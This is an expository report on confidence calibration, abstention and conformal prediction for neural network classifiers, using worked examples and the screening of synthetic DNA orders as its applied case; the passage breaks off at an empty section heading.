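# Abstention, Confidence Sets and Calibration for Neural Network Classifiers, with DNA Order Screening as the Applied Case

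## What a classifier's confidence means and three ways to act on doubt

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a stretch of DNA, to one label on a fixed list. Every classifier makes mistakes, and a label alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. Statisticians have three main remedies. Calibration adjusts the confidence scores attached to predictions until they match how often the predictions are right. Selective classification lets the classifier abstain on some inputs. Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses. Medical imaging already depends on confidence scores. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) describes how images with low-confidence predictions go to a physician, and warns that this review misses mistakes made with high confidence.

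Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a demanding applied case. Companies make DNA to a customer's specification, and a few of the sequences a customer could order would help to build a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A program can flag orders for a person to review before they ship. Hazardous orders are so rare that a program that passed everything would still be right almost every time, but one missed hazard could do far more harm than many false alarms. Few people have the expertise to review an order, so sending every doubtful one to a person stops working once too many orders look doubtful.

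### From logits to a confidence score

A neural network classifier computes one raw number per label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive scores that sum to one:

score of label k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Take a network that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox, and suppose that for one photograph the logits are 2.8, 0 and 2.0. Their exponentials are 16.4, 1.0 and 7.4, which add up to 24.8, so the softmax scores are 0.66, 0.04 and 0.30. The prediction is "cat", and the usual confidence score is the largest of the three, 0.66. (A confidence score is any number attached to a prediction that is meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely right.)

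The scores look like probabilities because the formula makes them positive and makes them sum to one, but it guarantees nothing more. A photograph of a teapot would also get three scores that sum to one. The formula doesn't ensure that predictions scored at 0.66 are right 66% of the time, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that networks of that time were typically right less often than their scores implied.

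Developers need to check the scores on data that the network has not learned from, so they split their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training data to set the network's internal weights, the calibration set to correct the scores or choose a threshold, and the test data only to measure the result. Scores on the training data make the network look better than it is. As Guo and colleagues explain, once the network classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, training can still reduce its loss (the penalty that training minimises) by pushing the confidence higher. A calibration set need not be large. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use about 500 examples in their opening illustration and consider 1,000 enough for most purposes.

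### Ten photographs

The photographs and scores in this table are invented, and the scores are assumed to be calibrated. The abstaining classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 0.70, and the prediction set contains every label with a score of at least 0.25.

| Photo | Cat / dog / fox | True label | Report a probability | Abstain below 0.70 | Return a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
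| 1 | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 | cat | cat, 97% | cat | {cat} |
| 2 | 0.03 / 0.95 / 0.02 | dog | dog, 95% | dog | {dog} |
| 3 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.92 | fox | fox, 92% | fox | {fox} |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.06 / 0.04 | cat | cat, 90% | cat | {cat} |
| 5 | 0.08 / 0.86 / 0.06 | fox | dog, 86% (wrong) | dog (wrong) | {dog} (misses) |
| 6 | 0.10 / 0.12 / 0.78 | fox | fox, 78% | fox | {fox} |
| 7 | 0.66 / 0.04 / 0.30 | cat | cat, 66% | abstains | {cat, fox} |
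| 8 | 0.12 / 0.58 / 0.30 | fox | dog, 58% (wrong) | abstains | {dog, fox} |
| 9 | 0.52 / 0.40 / 0.08 | cat | cat, 52% | abstains | {cat, dog} |
| 10 | 0.36 / 0.38 / 0.26 | cat | dog, 38% (wrong) | abstains | {cat, dog, fox} |

Seven of the ten predictions are right. The ten confidence scores add up to 7.5, so a user who trusted them would have expected seven or eight correct answers, though ten photographs are far too few to test calibration properly. Reporting a probability leaves the decision to the user. Someone for whom an error would be serious can ignore predictions with less than 95% confidence, while someone sorting holiday pictures can accept one at 52%.

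With abstention, the classifier answers six of the ten photographs, an answer rate of 60%, and gets one wrong. Its selective risk, the error rate among the inputs it answers, is therefore 17%, compared with 30% if it had to answer everything. Raising the threshold to 0.88 leaves four answers and no errors, while lowering it to 0.50 gives nine answers and two errors, a selective risk of 22%. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against answer rate for every possible threshold.

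The prediction sets contain the true label for nine out of ten photographs. Some sets give the user very little information. For example, the set for photo 10 contains all three labels, so it rules nothing out. But the set for photo 8 still rules out "cat", whereas the abstaining classifier returns no label for that photo.

The threshold and the prediction set both fail on photo 5, which shows a fox, because all three methods use the network's scores and those scores strongly favour "dog". A calibrated 86% does at least imply a 14% chance of error, but no threshold can recover information that the scores lack. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about prediction sets. If the scores are random noise, the sets still contain the true label at the promised rate, but only because they hold a large enough random sample of all the labels.

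### The level of the scores and their order

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, for every value p, a prediction with confidence p has probability p of being correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

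Ranking depends on the order of the confidence scores, and it is good when correct predictions score higher than wrong ones. Here are two other lists of scores for the same ten predictions.

| Photo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| List A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
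| List B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

List A is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.97, an accuracy of 0.70, and an ECE of 0.27 using ten equal bins. But a threshold of 0.96 separates all its right answers from all its wrong ones. List B has an ECE of zero but is useless for abstention, because any threshold either accepts or rejects all ten predictions.

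Examples like List B have a long history. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) compares two calibrated weather forecasters. One gives a 50% chance of rain every day, while the other says only 0% or 100% and is always right. The first forecaster lacks what statisticians call sharpness or refinement, terms that *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) applies to classifiers. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) gives a general way to build a calibrated but useless classifier, which is to ignore the input and always report how common each class is. If one DNA order in a thousand were hazardous, a program that assigned every order a 0.1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would never single out a hazardous order.

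For abstention, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, required only that scores rank predictions coherently, not that they be true probabilities. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good abstention. They acknowledge that perfectly calibrated scores make it easier to choose a threshold, since answering only above 0.8 keeps the error rate below 20% without any further fitting. With List A, a user would have to find the right threshold on labelled data.

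Repairing the calibration may therefore do nothing for abstention. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier with an ideal ordering that accepts all the correct predictions before any wrong one. For the ten photographs, the ideal ordering would allow seven answers without an error, while the scores in the first table allow four. Any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves this gap unchanged.

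Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number before the softmax, is a partial exception when there are more than two labels. Suppose one photograph has scores of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185 and another has 0.51, 0.489 and 0.001. Dividing the logits by two changes the top scores to 0.48 and 0.49, so the second photograph now ranks above the first. In practice, the order changes little. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three network designs with CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. It lowered the ECE for each design but barely changed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the predictions, reduced the shortfall most.

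One recent result seems to contradict this. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined models for 25 clinical conditions and found that when calibration was poor on the positive cases, which were under-represented, abstention tended to help less and sometimes made results worse. This is a correlation across conditions. A model that has learned little about a rare condition would probably score its cases too high or too low and also rank them badly, and correcting the level of the scores alone would not fix the ranking. Poor calibration on the rare class still seems useful as a warning sign, especially in DNA screening, where the rare class is the one that matters.

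### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has two meanings in the literature. Geifman and El-Yaniv mean the share of inputs that the classifier answers. Angelopoulos and Bates mean the probability that a prediction set contains the true label. In the table of ten photographs, the first is 60% and the second is 90%. A reader who confuses them can get both the number and its relation to errors wrong, because answering more inputs usually brings more errors, while sets with higher coverage miss the true label less often. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept or reject an input and another to build a prediction set for each accepted input, and it calls the share accepted "coverage". From here on, this report calls that share the answer rate and uses "coverage" only for prediction sets.

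"Calibration" also has two meanings. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) uses the word only for the conformal procedure, in which held-out data determine the size of the prediction sets. In this report, a calibrated classifier is one whose probabilities match its accuracy, and a calibration set is held-out data used for either purpose.

### What the guarantees assume

Most guarantees in this field assume that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, so that knowing the earlier ones does not help to predict the next. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as one that is equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, shuffling the positions leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws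 from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are also exchangeable, because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely.

The 0.25 cut-off in the first table shows why the order of the scores is enough. Suppose it came from 19 calibration photographs. For each one, we compute one minus the softmax score of the true label, so a large value means the network gave that label a low score, and we sort the 19 values. A new photograph also has such a value, although we can't compute it without knowing the label. If all 20 photographs are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new value is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest calibration value. If that calibration value is 0.75, keeping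 every label with a softmax score of at least 0.25 will include the true label 90% of the time. This holds even if the network is bad, but the sets will be larger.

It does assume that the new photograph resembles the old ones. A lens that gathers dust through the week breaks exchangeability, because Friday's pictures are blurrier than Monday's. A customer who keeps altering a DNA sequence until it passes screening would also break it.

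Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over two things, one of which is which examples happen to be in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates show that with 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, a user's long-run coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. With 19 examples, their formula gives a standard deviation in coverage of six to seven percentage points.

The other average is over the inputs, and it is more worrying for a safety screen. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which group A makes up 90% and group B 10%. Sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B meet a 90% coverage guarantee. If group B were instead hazardous DNA orders, at one in a thousand, a method could miss every one of them and still have 99.9% coverage. Calibration and selective risk hide failures in the same way because they also average over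 many inputs.

No method can guarantee its accuracy exactly for each input separately without assumptions about the distribution of the data. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) look for weaker guarantees that are still achievable. One such guarantee covers groups that the user names in advance. For DNA screening, the natural group is the hazardous orders, but they are rare, so labelled examples of them are the hardest to collect.

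## The reject option and conformal prediction before deep networks, 1957 to 2016

Abstention is the oldest of the three remedies, and it began in work on machines that read printed characters. Worn type and electrical noise make some characters too unclear to read reliably. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the choice between reading a character and rejecting it as a problem in decision theory. He assigned a loss to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In 1970 he published a fuller analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections. Statisticians now call his solution Chow's rule.

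### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. For an input x, let p(x) be the probability of its most likely label. A classifier that answers with that label will be wrong with probability 1 − p(x), so that is the expected cost of answering. Any other label would be wrong at least as often. Abstaining costs c whatever the input is. The total cost is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input doesn't change the cost of any other, so the best policy takes the cheaper option each time:

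answer if 1 − p(x) ≤ c, which is the same as p(x) ≥ 1 − c; otherwise abstain.

With c = 0.1, ten abstentions count as much as one error, and the classifier should answer only when the largest class probability is at least 0.9. If the scores for the ten earlier photographs of cats, dogs and foxes are true probabilities, four photographs reach 0.9. Their chances of error are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10, so answering them gives an expected loss of 0.26. Abstaining on the other six adds 0.60, for a total of 0.86. Answering all ten would give 2.48, and abstaining on all ten would give 1.00. The earlier threshold of 0.70 gives 1.02, slightly worse than never answering. That threshold would suit a user with c = 0.3.

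When the penalty c for abstaining is high enough, the rule never abstains. With three labels this happens once c reaches 2/3, because the largest of the three probabilities is always at least 1/3. With two labels it happens once c reaches 1/2.

Errors often differ in severity. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule for any loss function: abstain when the expected loss of the prediction, given the input, is at least c, the loss from abstaining. For a program that reads medical scans, the loss might be 100 for a missed tumour, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral to a physician. If the probability of a tumour is p, answering "no tumour" has an expected loss of 100p, so the program should give that answer only when p is below 0.005. Answering "tumour" has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the program should give that answer only when p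 is above 0.5. It should refer every other scan to the physician, including one with a 99% chance of showing no tumour.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. Chow took the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise as known, whereas a neural network only estimates the probabilities. If predictions scored 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, the rule with c = 0.1 will still answer those inputs, with an expected loss of 0.15 each, compared with 0.10 for abstaining. The scores may also be too high for one class and too low for another. No single threshold can correct that, but a separate threshold for each class might.

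The rule tolerates bad calibration unless it moves an input across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a classifier only has to determine which side of the threshold a probability is on. With two labels and c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both exceed 0.8.

Chow showed in 1970 that true probabilities also let a user calculate the error rate from the rejection decisions, without any labels. For the six photographs with scores above 0.70, the chances of error add up to 0.62, so the expected error rate is about 10%. In practice someone still has to check labels, because any mistake in the probabilities can make the calculated rate wrong.

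### Selective classification without costs

Many users can't say what an abstention costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an automatic driving system that hands control back to the driver, where any figure for the cost would be hard to defend. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, described abstention without costs. Their selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The classifier f chooses a label, and the selection function g decides whether to give it, with g(x) = 1 for an answer and g(x) = 0 for an abstention. (In their most general version, g can also be a probability of answering.) Two quantities describe the pair:

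answer rate = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here E is the average over the population, Y is the true label, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Multiplying by g removes the errors on inputs that the classifier declines to answer, and dividing by the answer rate gives the error rate among its answers. On a labelled sample, Geifman and El-Yaniv replace both averages with counts of examples, answers and errors.

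A user can now set a limit on the selective risk, such as 2%, and ask for the highest answer rate that meets it. Chow's rule limits the chance of error on every answer to c, whereas a limit on selective risk applies only to the average. The six photographs above 0.70 have an average chance of error of about 10%, but the least certain of them has a 22% chance. With a limit of 11% on the selective risk, the classifier could answer all six, while Chow's rule with c = 0.11 would reject two. This difference matters for a safety screen because many easy cases can keep the average low enough for the classifier to answer some quite doubtful ones.

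The risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk after each additional example is answered, from the highest score to the lowest. The last column of the table gives the selective risk of the ideal ordering, which puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Answer rate | Selective risk | Ideal ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
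| 0.86 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.78 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.66 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.52 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.38 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The curve doesn't rise steadily. Lowering the threshold from 0.86 to 0.66 adds two correct answers and reduces the selective risk from 20% to 14%. With only ten photographs, much of this is chance, but even over a whole population a stricter threshold doesn't necessarily lower the error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates say this is why a guarantee on selective risk takes more work than one on coverage.

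If the scores are true probabilities, no other selection function based on the same inputs can achieve a lower curve. Suppose a rule answers one input with a 20% chance of error and rejects an equally common one with a 5% chance. Rejecting the first and answering the second reduces the errors without changing the answer rate. Such swaps are possible until no answered input is more likely to be wrong than any rejected one. Chow had already considered this version of the problem in 1957, as the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. The version with a limit on the selective risk took longer to solve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that earlier work had solved it only in special cases, even for a known distribution.

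Engineers drew such curves well before 2010. Geist and Wilkinson studied the First Census OCR Systems Conference, where more than 25 organisations submitted their programs' readings of handwritten digits with confidence scores. They plotted the error rate against the share of digits rejected, from none up to 15%, and found that a single three-parameter formula fitted the results very well. The formula corresponded to a way of rejecting digits that they considered inherently inefficient, and nearly all the organisations seemed to share it. So classifiers other than deep networks also fall short of the ideal ordering.

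El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked whether a classifier could avoid all mistakes by abstaining on some inputs. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and that some rule in a known collection classifies everything correctly. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits all the training examples, and it answers a new input only when all of those rules give the same label. Suppose a machine part is faulty when a sensor reading reaches some unknown whole number. If parts with readings up to 40 have all been sound and parts with readings from 47 upwards have all been faulty, the cut-off could be anywhere from 41 to 47. All the remaining rules label a reading of 30 sound and a reading of 60 faulty. They give different labels to readings from 41 to 46, so the classifier abstains on those. When it answers, it can't be wrong, because the correct rule is among those that remain.

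For a finite collection of rules, the share of inputs rejected shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy with zero errors can answer more. But for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a line or its equivalent in more dimensions, they constructed a distribution on which any strategy that guarantees zero errors must reject everything. They still guaranteed a useful answer rate for data from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Real data rarely come with noise-free labels or a known collection of rules that includes a perfect one. A deep network can also represent so many different functions that two of them would probably give different answers on almost any new input. Later work on deep networks went back to thresholds on a score and accepted a small error rate.

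### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes much weaker assumptions, but it guarantees something different. It began with the theory of random sequences. As Angelopoulos and Bates recount, Vladimir Vovk studied in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov, who wanted to say what makes a finite sequence look random. In a long row of zeros with a single 1, the 1 stands out, and a very short computer program can identify it. Identifying a particular zero takes a longer program, because the program has to specify that zero's position. This measure of how atypical an item is later became the nonconformity score.

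Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he was writing the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. Their original method, now called full conformal prediction, tries every possible label for a new input and trains a new model each time with that guess added to the data. It uses all the data for both training and calibration, but retraining a large network for every candidate label is impractical. In 2002 Vovk and Gammerman, with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, introduced the split version, which trains only once:

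1. Train a model on the training data. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger when label y fits input x less well. One minus the softmax score of y is a common choice.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its true label.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the share of misses the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
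4. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

For n = 99 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score. If that score is 0.65, the prediction set contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.35. The photograph with scores of 0.52 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.08 for fox gets the set {cat, dog}. A photograph with scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 gets an empty set, which is an odd result when the classifier finds all three labels almost equally likely. Researchers have since designed other scores for deep classifiers, some of which avoid this problem.

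The n + 1 in the formula counts the new example along with the n calibration examples. With ten calibration scores and α = 0.1, taking 90% of ten would give the 9th smallest score. A new example falls at or below that score with probability 9/11, or 82%, which is below the 90% target. The formula instead gives k = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, which raises the probability to 10/11, or 91%.

The proof that coverage reaches 1 − α generalises the earlier argument with 19 photographs. It assumes that the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable and, for now, that no two scores are equal.

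1. **The scores are exchangeable.** The score function depends only on the training data, so it is already fixed when it meets the other n + 1 examples. Applying one fixed function to exchangeable examples gives exchangeable scores.
2. **Coverage is a statement about one score.** Let S be the new example's score with its true label. By the construction of the set, the set contains the true label exactly when S ≤ q.
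3. **It is also a statement about a rank.** Rank all n + 1 scores from smallest to largest. If S is below the k-th smallest calibration score, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than S, so its rank is at most k. If S is above that score, at least k are smaller, so its rank is at least k + 1. Therefore S ≤ q exactly when the rank of S is at most k.
4. **Every rank is equally likely.** Exchangeability means that S is as likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 scores as the second smallest, and so on. The probability that its rank is at most k is k/(n+1).
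5. **Rounding gives both bounds.** Since k comes from rounding (n+1)(1−α) up, it is at least (n+1)(1−α) and less than (n+1)(1−α) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives

1 − α ≤ coverage < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

If k exceeds n, the set contains every label and coverage is 100%, so the lower bound still holds. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so they can invalidate only the upper bound. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest breaking ties by adding a little random noise to the scores. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the bounds are 90% and 91%, and without ties the coverage is exactly 90/100.

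The first step fails if the network has trained on the calibration examples. The network would then give their true labels unusually high softmax scores, the threshold would be too low, and the true labels of new examples would fall outside their prediction sets too often. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the training data can come from a different source than the calibration and new examples, as long as those examples are exchangeable with each other once training is over.

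The same set can also be found by running a statistical test on each label. The test counts the calibration scores that are at least as large as the label's own score, adds one, and divides by n + 1 to give a p-value. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is greater than α. A low p-value means that the new photograph, if it had that label, would be more unusual than nearly all the calibration photographs. If only four of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the score for "fox", the p-value is 5/100, and the set for α = 0.1 leaves "fox" out.

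### How much calibration data the guarantee needs

A user's long-run coverage depends on which calibration set they draw, and Vovk found its exact distribution for independent draws. Replacing each score with the share of the population that has a smaller score turns the n calibration scores into n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, its coverage is the k-th smallest of these draws, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

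For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.030,

or about three percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets of this size give a long-run coverage below 85%. With 999 examples the standard deviation falls to about one point, and with 9,999 to 0.3 points. Each further reduction is expensive, because halving the spread takes about four times as much data.

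A strict target also requires a minimum number of examples. The threshold is finite only if k is no larger than n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. That is 9 examples for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001. With 998 examples and α = 0.001, k = ⌈999 × 0.999⌉ = 999, but there are only 998 scores, so every prediction set contains every label. In terms of p-values, the smallest possible value is 1/(n+1), which here is 1/999. This is greater than 0.001, so no label can be excluded.

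With 999 examples, the bare minimum, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one mislabelled example can set it. Across calibration sets, the miss rate averages 0.1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. A user has a 0.998⁹⁹⁹, or about 14%, chance of ending up with a true miss rate above 0.2%, twice the target. If the guarantee has to hold for hazardous DNA orders in particular, all 999 examples must be hazardous orders.

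In some applications, the true label arrives after each prediction, so every new example can be added to the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates cite a 2002 proof that errors in this online form of conformal prediction are independent from one step to the next. On exchangeable data, the long-run error rate therefore settles near the target and no longer depends on which examples happened to be in one fixed calibration set.

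### Calibration before 2017

Chow's rule needs probabilities, and many of the classifiers that people used around 2000 didn't produce any. A support vector machine, for example, separates two classes with a boundary and gives each input a signed distance f from it. In 1999 John Platt proposed turning that distance into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

probability of the positive class = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))

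The user chooses the values of A and B that make the observed labels in a labelled data set most likely. With A = −2 and B = 0.5, distances of 0, 1 and 2 become probabilities of 0.38, 0.82 and 0.97. When A is negative, the curve keeps the inputs in the same order, from least to most likely positive. Platt moved the target values slightly away from 0 and 1 to guard against overfitting. With eight positive examples, the target for each is 0.9. Temperature scaling later adapted the idea to networks with many labels.

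Platt scaling works badly if the true relation between score and probability isn't S-shaped. Isotonic regression, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied to classifiers in 2002, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The method sorts the calibration examples by score and assigns 1 to each positive and 0 to each negative. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never decrease. The labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Because the method assumes so little, it needs enough data to be reliable. In this example, it assigns a probability of 100% based on only two cases, and it gives equal probabilities to two inputs that had different scores. Penso still lists both methods alongside temperature scaling among the standard corrections for a trained network.

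Vovk and his colleagues connected this work to conformal prediction. Their Venn–Abers predictors of 2012 fit an isotonic regression twice for each new input, once with the input labelled positive and once with it labelled negative, and report both probabilities. The probability fitted with the true label is calibrated, but the user can't tell which one that is. This hardly matters when the two are close, and a wide gap is a sign of too little data.

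In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana compared the probabilities that different learning methods produced on binary tasks. Support vector machines and boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, pushed predictions away from 0 and 1. Platt scaling suits that kind of distortion. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat related pieces of evidence as if they were independent, pushed predictions towards 0 and 1. Isotonic regression could correct either pattern, but Platt scaling did better when the calibration set had fewer than about a thousand examples.

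The neural networks in the comparison had neither distortion. They were well calibrated after training, and neither correction improved them much. In 2005, this was a good reason to treat a network's output as a probability and use it directly in Chow's rule. But these networks were small, and each chose between only two labels.

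## The 2017 finding that modern networks are overconfident

By 2017, it was no longer safe to read a network's output as a probability. Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. One was LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and the other was a ResNet, a newer design, with 110 layers. The ResNet got 28% of the test photographs wrong, compared with 45% for LeNet. But the ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy.

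### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence score p, a fraction p of the predictions with that score are correct. We can't check this directly on a finite test set, because scores can take any value between 0 and 1 and few predictions share exactly the same one. The usual solution is to sort the predictions by confidence into bins of equal width, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the accuracy, acc(B), with the average confidence, conf(B), in each bin B.

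A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Two summary numbers go with the diagram, the ECE and the maximum calibration error (MCE). For n predictions in M bins,

ECE = Σ (number of predictions in Bₘ / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

MCE = the largest |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)| over all bins

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.65. It gets 51 of the first group right and 26 of the second. The accuracies are 51/60 = 0.85 and 26/40 = 0.65, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, and the MCE is 0.10. If the first group had 600 predictions instead of 60, with the same accuracy, the ECE would rise to 0.094, but the reliability diagram would look the same because it doesn't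 show how many predictions are in each bin.

The MCE is meant for high-risk uses, where the worst gap matters more than the average one. Unfortunately it is very noisy. If one bin holds only two predictions, both with a confidence of 0.35 and both wrong, the MCE is at least 0.35 however good the other bins are. In one of the experiments by Guo and colleagues, on film reviews with five possible ratings, a correction lowered the ECE from 6.7% to 2.6% while the MCE rose from 28% to 45%. They warned that the MCE seems very sensitive to the choice of bins and suits small test sets badly, and they used the ECE as their main measure. (The ECE has flaws of its own, which later researchers examined.)

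### Ten datasets

The full study covered six image datasets and four text datasets. The image datasets showed birds, cars, house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), everyday scenes and objects (ImageNet), and a range of subjects in small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The text datasets were two collections of news articles, 20 Newsgroups and Reuters, and a set of film reviews that the researchers used once with two labels and once with five. They split each dataset into training, calibration and test data. For CIFAR-100, they used 45,000 photographs for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. They computed the ECE with 15 bins.

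Across 19 combinations of dataset and network, the ECE before correction was typically between 4% and 10%. It was highest on CIFAR-100, where the 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. When a network is overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. In that case this ResNet, with an accuracy of 72%, would have had an average confidence of about 89%. The problem also appeared in networks that classify text.

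The gap in calibration error between old and new networks depends heavily on the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, LeNet's ECE was 4.85%, which is not negligible but is less than a third of the ResNet's. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, LeNet's ECE was 3.0% and the newer networks had between 3.3% and 4.6%.

SVHN and Reuters were exceptions, with ECEs of 0.44% and 0.85%. The networks misclassified only 2.0% and 3.0% of the test examples. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so a network that is right 98% of the time can't be overconfident by more than two percentage points on average. Guo and colleagues noted that the ratio of ECE to error was similar to that on other datasets. It was 0.22 for SVHN and 0.29 for Reuters, compared with 0.25 for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, though it was 0.59 for a ResNet on CIFAR-100. High accuracy in DNA screening also leaves little room for average overconfidence,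 so a low ECE there is weak evidence of good calibration.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

LeNet and a 110-layer ResNet differ in many ways at once, so the researchers varied four features separately.

They first varied only the number of layers in ResNets with 64 filters per layer. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.) Then they fixed the depth at 14 layers and varied the number of filters. In both series, ECE grew substantially with network size, even where the error rate fell. The smallest networks were already somewhat miscalibrated.

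The third feature was batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers and makes training faster and more stable. Adding it to a six-layer network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, at both high and low learning rates.

The fourth factor is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. By 2015 the best ImageNet networks used about a tenth as much weight decay as their predecessors. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore probably choose too little for good calibration.

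Guo and colleagues observed that miscalibration went along with larger networks and weaker regularisation in a small number of designs, but wrote that they "cannot claim causality". The pattern for size does not hold for all networks. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found families of networks whose calibration improves as they grow.

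### How the log loss can rise while the error falls

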